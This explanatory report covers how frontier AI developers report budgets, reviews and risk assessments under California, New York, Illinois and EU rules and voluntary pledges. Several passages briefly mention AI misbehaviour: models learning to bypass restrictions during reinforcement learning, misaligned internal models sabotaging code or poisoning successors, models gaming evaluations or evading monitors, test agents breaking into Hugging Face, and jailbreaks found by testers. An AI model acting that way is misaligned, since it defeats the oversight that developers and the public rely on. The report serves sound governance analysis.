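# Public reporting of budgets, review processes and risk assessments for frontier AI training projects

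## What a frontier training project is, and who could be told about it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and some of the work can endanger people unconnected with the company. Public reporting here means that a developer tells the public, or a trusted body acting for the public, what it spends on a new model, who reviews the work and what dangers it carries. Governments that pay for particle colliders, large telescopes and high-containment laboratories have long asked for such accounts. AI developers are mostly private companies spending their investors' money, and much of what they publish appears only when they release a product.

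A training project is all the work that leads to one new frontier model: experiments, data, pre-training, reinforcement learning, testing and internal use. A training run is one continuous computation that adjusts a model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. A project contains many runs, most of them small.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

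Researchers start by training small models to compare designs, data and settings, then use the promising choices at a larger scale. Meanwhile, staff and contractors collect examples from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of data, labour and computation for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars.

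In pre-training, the developer passes billions or trillions of those examples through the model. With text, the model usually has to predict the next word or part of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not apply it consistently.

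Post-training makes the base model useful. The developer trains it further on chosen examples and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether code works. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An outsider who watches only the size of the pre-training run will therefore tend to underestimate the model's capabilities.

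Testing overlaps with these stages, because developers alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specification. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for misalignment, meaning the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The developer's own staff or systems then use the model, which is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this stage at weeks or months before a possible release. At release, the developer sells access to the model through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

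Money and danger fall at different points in this sequence.

| Stage | Where the money goes | How harm can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Researchers' pay, many small runs | Little from the small models; thieves may want the methods |
| Pre-training | Chips and electricity for one very large run | Thieves may copy the finished weights |
| Reinforcement learning | More computation, human raters, practice tasks | A model with tools may learn to get round its limits |
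| Testing | Specialist staff, outside testers, computation | Testers provoke dangerous behaviour, which may escape the test environment |
| Internal deployment | Computation to run the model for staff | Insiders may misuse the model, or it may damage the code and research it works on |
| Release | Computation for customers, filters, monitoring | Misuse at scale; nobody can recall published weights |

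A developer has to buy or rent the chips before the main run starts, so it commits much of the money before it can know what the model will be able to do. Stopping later is expensive because idle chips still cost money. The danger from the model's own behaviour grows after pre-training, once the developer gives it tools and tasks. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a concern from the news site Axios that a model under reinforcement learning could learn to bypass safety restrictions if doing so raises its score. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI favours written safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

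Internal deployment can carry risks that release does not, even though the users are employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that employees often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company may let an internal system change code or launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) explains that if such a model were misaligned or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code, or poison the training data of its successors.

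### Why release is a late moment

Harm can occur during training and testing, before a report released with the product would appear. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes risks as now emerging during development. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

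The release may also never happen. According to the Axios report, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have asked whether their most advanced internal models might become too capable to release safely, though the sources are anonymous and the claim deserves some caution. If a developer kept such a model for its own use, a duty that begins at release would never apply. Kwon and Casper trace the problem to product regulation, which assumes that risk starts when a company puts something on the market. They contrast it with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and drug trials, where companies submit protocols before testing starts.

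Reporting at release has the advantage that most of the test results are in. A report made before the main training run can only give plans and forecasts. The practical answer is probably several reports, with the early ones short.

### The budget, the record of review and the risk assessment

A budget lists what a project will cost and what the money will buy. Taxpayers read a public telescope's budget to see whether the money is well spent. Readers of a private AI project's budget would instead want to know how large the project is compared with the last one, and how much of it goes to safety. The budget would be most useful to officials trying to anticipate the next model.

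Existing proposals cover the budget in less detail than the other two documents. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), in which Anthropic suggests rules for its own industry, uses money only to determine which companies to cover. Its example thresholds are revenue on the order of $100 million a year, or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion. Charnock and colleagues' list of disclosures includes the share of computation that goes to internally deployed models, but no sums of money.

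A review record lists who examined the project, when, what material they had, what they concluded and what the developer did in response. Anyone who has to rely on the developer's claims needs this record to judge how far to trust those claims. It matters most when the review was independent, meaning that the reviewers did not answer to the project's managers and could state their own conclusions.

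A risk assessment describes what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it would be, which safeguards exist and what risk remains. It is for the people who could be harmed and the officials who have to protect them. Developers already write several kinds of documents that contain parts of a risk assessment.

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one, after sixteen promised to do so around the Seoul summit of 2024. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company withholds a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans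 a release.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known limits and safeguards. A risk report gives the developer's view of how much risk its models and practices pose, including risk it has not removed, and can cover models that outsiders have never seen. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to older safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats them as a goal, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

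Developers that have safety frameworks don't necessarily commit to publishing the resulting risk assessments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found that only three commit to ongoing public disclosure of their risk assessments, while most just list the areas of risk they consider.

### Four audiences

The public is the widest audience, and a developer cannot tell it anything in confidence. It includes customers, journalists, academics and investors, along with rival companies and criminals.

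A government can keep information secret and still act on it by warning hospitals, preparing defences or changing the law. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), Britain's parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that a government accountable to Parliament must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. It adds that the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither early access to models nor disclosure of incidents. American guidance on incidents in training and evaluation is also voluntary. Three federal agencies include notifying government among their recommended steps, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

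Vetted reviewers are outside specialists who see confidential material under agreed conditions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 arrangement under which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work with OpenAI's internal models and systems. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved intermediate versions of a model, and may question the engineers responsible.

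A developer's own board is one audience for disclosure, because directors can stop a project but know mainly what managers tell them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names misuse by insiders, theft and harmful autonomous action as dangers that can arise before public deployment. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice any of these in time, which makes it more important that the board hears of them.

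David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. The four groups need different information about a weakness like this. A reviewer needs the details to check the repair. The board needs to know how serious the weakness is and whether work should continue until it is fixed. A government needs to know whether the same weakness could expose others. The public has a claim to know that a reviewer looked, found problems and saw them fixed, but a working description of an unfixed vulnerability would mostly help attackers.

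Sometimes different audiences can be told the same thing at different times. News of a new pre-training run is much more valuable to competitors months before release than afterwards. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling auditors and regulators first how an internal model relates to the public ones, then telling the public after a short delay. Most such cases can be settled by considering what the audience could do with the fact and what others could do with it if it spread.

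*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information. If only reviewers get the detail, the public needs at least to know what the reviewers saw and who chose what to show them.

### The case for reporting

The most concrete benefit of public reporting is that it gives others time to prepare. Software companies need time to repair flaws that a new model will be able to find, and health and security agencies need time to plan. Regular figures on what internal models can do, such as scores on software engineering tests, would let outsiders notice a jump in ability before release.

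Reporting also makes developers accountable, because people can hold a company to what it has published. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and presented transparency as a way to improve accountability, competition and public trust. Anthropic would go further and make it unlawful for a developer to lie about complying with its own framework.

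Outsiders can improve the risk assessment itself. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their safeguards. The testers found ways round them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a safeguard across many requests), and the companies used the results to strengthen the safeguards. This is good evidence for giving experts access, but much weaker evidence for publication, since the testers worked in private.

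Finally, lawmakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), presents California's 2025 law on frontier AI as a response. In this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, public bodies verify the claims, and later laws can draw on what is learned.

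### The case against

Reports cost money and take up the time of people who could be doing safety work. Complex tests are also hard to run reliably. Anthropic argues that rigid official standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. As a developer, it has an interest in saying so, but the methods do change quickly. For the largest companies, the expense of reporting is probably small compared with the cost of a project, but it might not be for a small firm, which is the reason for exempting firms below a threshold.

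Publishing a budget or a description of internal workflows may reveal a company's strategy to competitors. Less obviously, news that one company has moved much of its computation to internal research could push competitors to hurry. Charnock and colleagues would publish only summaries or normalised figures and give the rest to regulators or to reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements. That works for most numbers, but a summary vague enough to tell competitors nothing may also be uninformative to the public.

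Redaction, the removal of part of a document before a wider audience receives it, is meant to prevent misuse. Details of a dangerous capability can help someone cause harm, and details of a safeguard can help someone evade it. A misaligned model could also use a description of its own monitoring to avoid detection.

False reassurance is harder to prevent by redacting or delaying a report. The developer writes the report, chooses the tests and wants the project to go ahead. Even an honest report can mislead. Bengio and colleagues found that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. Reporting that a model passed its tests would then make people feel safer than they are. This objection is strongest against a risk assessment that nobody outside the company has checked, and weaker against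 one published with the record of its review, provided that readers look at both.

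## What laws and pledges already require developers to report

Developers of the largest AI models already have some legal duties to report. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union regulates them through its AI Act. Companies have also made voluntary pledges, most recently at the White House in September 2026. Most of these rules concern risk, and fewer concern outside review. Public reports are mostly due when a developer releases a model.

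California enacted the first state law on frontier AI transparency, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened the expert group behind the report by Bommasani and colleagues. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", since it relies on transparency. New York and Illinois then borrowed most of SB 53's wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as versions of one template.

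No comparable federal statute is in force, but all three states let their officials accept a federal standard for incident reporting if it is at least roughly as strict as the state's own.

### Which developers the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The definition does not mention earlier experiments, so the legal total is smaller than the project's full computation.

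Suppose a developer plans a main training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP at a steady 10^24 a day, followed by reinforcement learning that uses another 3 × 10^25. The model would still be under the 10^26 threshold when the main run ended after 90 days. It would cross the threshold a third of the way through reinforcement learning and finish at 1.2 × 10^26. But the California and New York definitions of "frontier developer" also include anyone who has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold. The company would therefore qualify from the first day, although most of its reports would not be due until release.

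A second threshold defines a "large frontier developer" as one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on these companies. A smaller firm above the computation threshold still has to publish basic facts about its model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the civil penalties in all three statutes for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

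A company can work out in advance whether it will cross these thresholds, but they are a rough guide to danger. They don't count the computation that a model uses while answering questions, even though Bengio and colleagues found that it contributes more and more to capability. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies, and whether outsiders can check.

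### What developers must publish

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other subjects, how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capability, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

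The law focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes many ordinary harms, such as biased decisions or bad medical advice, however many people they affect.

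The developer must also publish a transparency report at or before release. Every frontier developer's report includes basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card, as the main companies already did before the law existed.

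The requirement for summaries leaves developers a good deal of discretion. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that it used none. Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

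SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, which is close to what Anthropic had proposed. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

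New York and Illinois have nearly identical rules on frameworks and transparency reports, but Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Illinois has the same maximums.

Under all three laws, a developer releases a model when it makes the model available to a third party other than an outside evaluator. Use by the company's own staff alone is not a release, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report.

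### What developers tell the state in confidence

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to officials who need to know, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request.

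This is the part of SB 53 that comes closest to requiring reports on a project while it is under way. Its weakness is that the developer only has to summarise whatever assessments it has made, and the law leaves their method and depth to the company's framework. New York and Illinois copied the duty but gave officials a say over any change to the reporting schedule.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. In California, a developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that one has occurred. All three states require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

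The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if death or injury results
- loss of control of a model, if death or injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

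The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify under this list. It caused no reported deaths or injuries and presumably far less than a billion dollars of damage, so the break-in alone would probably not qualify. It might qualify if OpenAI's agents had also deceived the company to get around its monitoring, but the state would still have to decide whether the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. A rule meant to give early warning should arguably cover such an event more clearly.

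The public learns about incidents only through annual state reports that combine and anonymise them. California's first is due by January 2027, New York's by January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The laws cover only a few companies, so it may be hard to anonymise the incidents without removing most of the interesting detail.

California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process and share the resulting disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, which gives the board a source of information besides management. The final New York law has no whistleblower section.

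### Registration in New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer it.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adds a duty that California does not impose. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contact people and main owners. For a private company, that means anyone who holds 5 per cent or more, or did in the previous five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes, and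 pay a share of the office's running costs.

This is one of the few American filings that a company must make before it develops a model. It lists the developer's owners and a contact for the office to call, but includes nothing about the model or any upcoming large training run.

The office can consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples are information after an incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and copies of safety frameworks.

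### Outside audits in Illinois and California

Earlier drafts of New York's law included third-party audits, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois's law requires them, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this independent verification as the law's significant new element, compared with earlier rules that relied on developers' own documents.

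Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits and certain other duties start a year later. The disclosure statement, which resembles New York's but must be renewed every year, is required from January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The audit report has to explain any material deviation, assess the company's internal controls, describe the method and the kinds of information reviewed, and disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer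 pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The annual audit therefore gives the public a document on the company's safety practices every year, even if the company has released nothing. I think this is the biggest improvement on the California model.

The audit tests compliance, so a developer that writes a weak framework and follows it should pass. The state receives a redacted copy of the report, and the act also allows redactions when officials ask for the report. The auditor can see the full material under security conditions, but the officials who have to act on its findings might not see it.

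California has since started to build a system for outside verification that developers do not have to use. SB 813 places its duties on the state's Government Operations Agency and on independent verification organisations, which are bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 2028 to carry out its tasks for selecting and regulating these organisations. It must convene working groups on standards and procedures, and each organisation it designates must later report every year to the agency and the legislature.

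The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public register that must exist by January 2029, after which an unregistered person may not sell or conduct the audits that the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or accept an audit if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They must give the company a signed report. The two laws may make a future audit requirement workable, but for now they don't make any new information about training projects public.

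### The European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. Systemic risk means that the model's capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The main run in the earlier example would pass the EU threshold on its tenth day.

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The second condition exists because a company has to plan its use of chips well ahead, so it normally knows the approximate total before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines go further and expect a developer to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. Among the binding rules discussed here, the notification duty comes closest to requiring developers to announce a project early.

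The notice is still limited, since it goes to the Commission and serves to classify the model. The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify that can begin during training. A company that intended to keep a model for internal use and never offer it in Europe could plausibly argue that most of the act didn't apply.

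The act requires developers of the models it covers to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers must also keep technical documentation that the Commission can request, including the computation used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The public receives a summary of the training content, which is mostly of interest to copyright holders.

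The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, developers write a framework for managing systemic risk and send the Commission's AI Office a model report before putting the model on the market. The report covers the risks the company considered, the results of its evaluations, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Companies that sign the code also agree to assess models at set points during development, which they might define by the amount of training computation, but the model report is not due until release.

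The chapter normally requires independent outside evaluators as well. A developer can go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched and found no one suitable. Either exception could become important because few organisations can do this work.

The code covers a wider range of incidents than the American laws. It sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is killed or injured. The Hugging Face break-in fits that description much more easily than it fits the definitions in the state laws.

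Most of this material stays with the AI Office. Under the code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European official may therefore know much more than a Californian one, although the public in both places reads roughly the same system card. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must show its compliance another way. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

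### The American rule that would have covered training

The United States briefly had a federal policy that dealt with training directly. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to demand information from companies developing the largest models. The reporting threshold was 10^26 operations in training, which the states later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

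A covered company had to tell the government about current and planned training, how it protected the training process and the finished weights, who owned the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order also covered the owners of very large computing clusters.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it each quarter of any covered training run or computing cluster, including those planned for the following six months. The bureau could then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer.

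President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau never finalized the rule. The rule would have required developers to tell officials about a training run before it began, which none of the state laws does. The public would have learned little, since the answers were meant only for the government.

### What companies have promised

The Seoul commitments of May 2024, which led to most of the published safety frameworks, cover a longer period of a model's development than the American laws that followed. The sixteen companies that first signed agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

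The companies promised to report publicly on how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details out of proportion to the benefit to society. In those cases they were to share more with trusted parties, including their home governments. They also promised to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing risk. These promises cover much of what a good reporting system would need, but each company decides what is appropriate and proportionate, and no one can fine it for a bad decision.

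Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Its terms include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to "self-police" the development of AI.

An external auditor who reports only to the board could make a company's internal reports more reliable, but that alone doesn't let anyone outside the company see what the auditor found. The Illinois law will give the public considerably more information.

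### How the rules compare

The table counts a rule as covering the time of training if a developer has to report something about the work before release.

| Rule | What developers report, and to whom | When | Time of training | Money | Review | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework and transparency report to the public; internal-use summaries and incidents to the state | Report at release; summaries about quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Partly, through internal-use summaries | No | Extent of outside evaluation | Yes |
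| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing new; verifiers report to the state and auditors to their clients | Deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | No | No | Standards for reviewers | Indirectly |
| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53, plus an ownership statement to the state | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Partly, as in California | Owners only | Extent of outside evaluation | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | As New York, plus a redacted audit report to the public and the state | Audits yearly from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | Partly, as in California | Owners only | Yes, by an annual audit | Yes |
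| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Notice, model report and incidents to the Commission; training-content summary to the public | Notice within two weeks of expecting to pass the threshold; model report by release | Yes, through the early notice | No, but computation and energy on request | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes |
| Seoul commitments | Frameworks and progress to the public; more detail to trusted parties | No fixed schedule after the first frameworks | "As appropriate" | No | What part outsiders play | Yes |
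| White House Accord | Unclear what outsiders will receive | Signed September 2026 | Unclear | No known term | External auditor and board committee | Indirectly |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training plans, security measures and test results to the federal government | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Yes | No | No | Test results |

### The missing budget

None of the binding rules in the table requires a developer to report the expected or actual cost of a training project. The rules use monetary amounts to set which companies are covered, how serious a harm must be to count, and how large a fine can be.

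New York came closest to using training cost to decide which models its law covered. MultiState reports that the original RAISE Act applied only to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and whose computation had cost more than $100 million. A company would have had to calculate that cost to know whether the law applied, but the cost test alone would not have required it to publish the figure. The final version follows California and drops the cost test.

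The European documentation comes closest to a budget because it gives the computation, training time and energy used. An official can use these figures to roughly estimate the cost of the final training run. The estimate would leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the public cannot make it unless the developer discloses the same figures. Listed companies publish their total capital spending, but the total covers data centres for customers as well as for training, and isn't broken down by model.

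The omission of budgets is understandable, because legislators wrote these laws to prevent catastrophes and a dollar figure reveals little about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. New York's office has the power to add requirements, so it might be able to ask for more informative figures, such as the share of a project's budget spent on safeguards, but it would first have to decide that they help safety and transparency.

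## Deciding what counts as a project and when to report

Anyone who asks a developer for a budget, review record or risk assessment has to decide which work it should cover and what event should make it due. If the rule is badly designed, a developer can comply fully without reporting its most expensive failed project or a model that only its own staff use.

### An invented training run

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, starting on 1 March 2027, for the main pre-training run of a new model. Each chip performs an effective 10^15 operations a second, which allows for the time it spends waiting for data or for other chips. The manufacturer's stated peak speed would be higher, perhaps 2 × 10^15.

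The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, give a formula for the total. It multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed and the average share of that speed that the chips achieve. With a share of 50 per cent, the calculation is:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP

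Together the chips perform 10^20 operations a second, or 8.64 × 10^24 a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, after about 28 hours, early on 2 March. It passes 10^26, the American threshold, after about 11.6 days, on 12 March, and ends on 30 May. The developer does reinforcement learning from June to August. Its staff start using a version of the model on 1 July, and customers get it on 1 October.

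### Run, model, project or company

The run is the easiest unit to measure, because it has a start, an end and a known set of chips. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, training often fails partway. The developer then restarts from an earlier saved version. If the invented run failed on day 60 and restarted from the version saved on day 50, the ten repeated days would use another 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost as much as the American threshold. A report on the successful computation might not mention them. If the developer instead abandoned the run on day 60, there might be no report at all, although the run would have used 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the model's weights would still be worth stealing.

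Most existing rules use the model as the unit. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats any later development by the same company as part of the same model. A developer that continues reinforcement learning on an old model therefore has to keep adding to that model's compute total. A model that finished at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would pass 10^26 after less than two more days on the invented cluster. But a developer that has already notified the Commission about a model apparently does not have to notify it again when further training makes the model much more capable.

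Under the Commission's counting rules, a developer must count the computation it uses to generate private synthetic data, including examples it discards, but not safety tests, exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. When it makes a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger "parent" model, it can also leave out the parent's training. These exclusions are mostly sensible for estimating what a model can do, but they would make the total a poor budget. A company could train a very large parent, keep it for its own use and sell the small copy, and the copy's total would not include the computation used to train the parent.

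Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies because some dangers do not come from any single model. They describe a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is very dangerous alone, but the danger arises when one company holds both. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks, whose riskiness depends on how they behave from day to day, and contrast them with drugs, which rarely become more dangerous after they ship.

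Looking at the whole company is a good way to choose who has to report. It works less well for the reports themselves, because an annual company total can't show whether one project went over budget or which safeguards protected one model. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for requirements about particular models within a company-wide regime.

As a unit of reporting, the project falls between the model and the company, and it includes failed runs and models that the developer never releases. Its boundaries are hard to draw because an experiment may help several models and one base model may lead to several products, so a company could move an embarrassing cost from one project to another. The developer could limit this by opening a project in its records when it reserves chips for the main run, stating how it divides shared work, and keeping the project open until it files a final report. A company-wide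 test would then determine which developers report, and they would report on each project separately. Security and other matters that affect several projects would need a separate company report.

### What could make a report due

Computation is a popular trigger because it is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, according to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's CSET. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments often learn what a system can do only after training, when it may already be possible to steal it, so they use computation, which is known earlier, as a stand-in for capability. *Scaling laws*, observed regularities linking computation and data to performance, made this reasonable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that while developers relied mainly on larger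 pre-training runs, officials could roughly predict the next advance by watching the supply of chips and energy.

The link between training computation and capability has weakened. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computation when it answers. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside California's vetoed SB 1047. A computation threshold is still useful for advance notice of very large runs, but a developer that stays below it may have built something just as dangerous.

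Spending covers data, staff and failed attempts as well as chips, and a trigger that includes planned spending can work before training starts. But pay and chip prices change, so the same sum will buy a different project in two years. Bommasani and colleagues list cost as one of four possible bases for a threshold, along with the size of the developer, the properties of the model and its impact, such as the number of commercial users. Impact can't give early warning because it appears only after release.

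A reporting trigger based on capabilities would track the danger most closely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), by two writers who had disagreed about SB 1047, proposes telling the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. But a company could avoid the duty by not looking for new capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this incentive perverse, since the public relies on the same companies to discover what their models can do.

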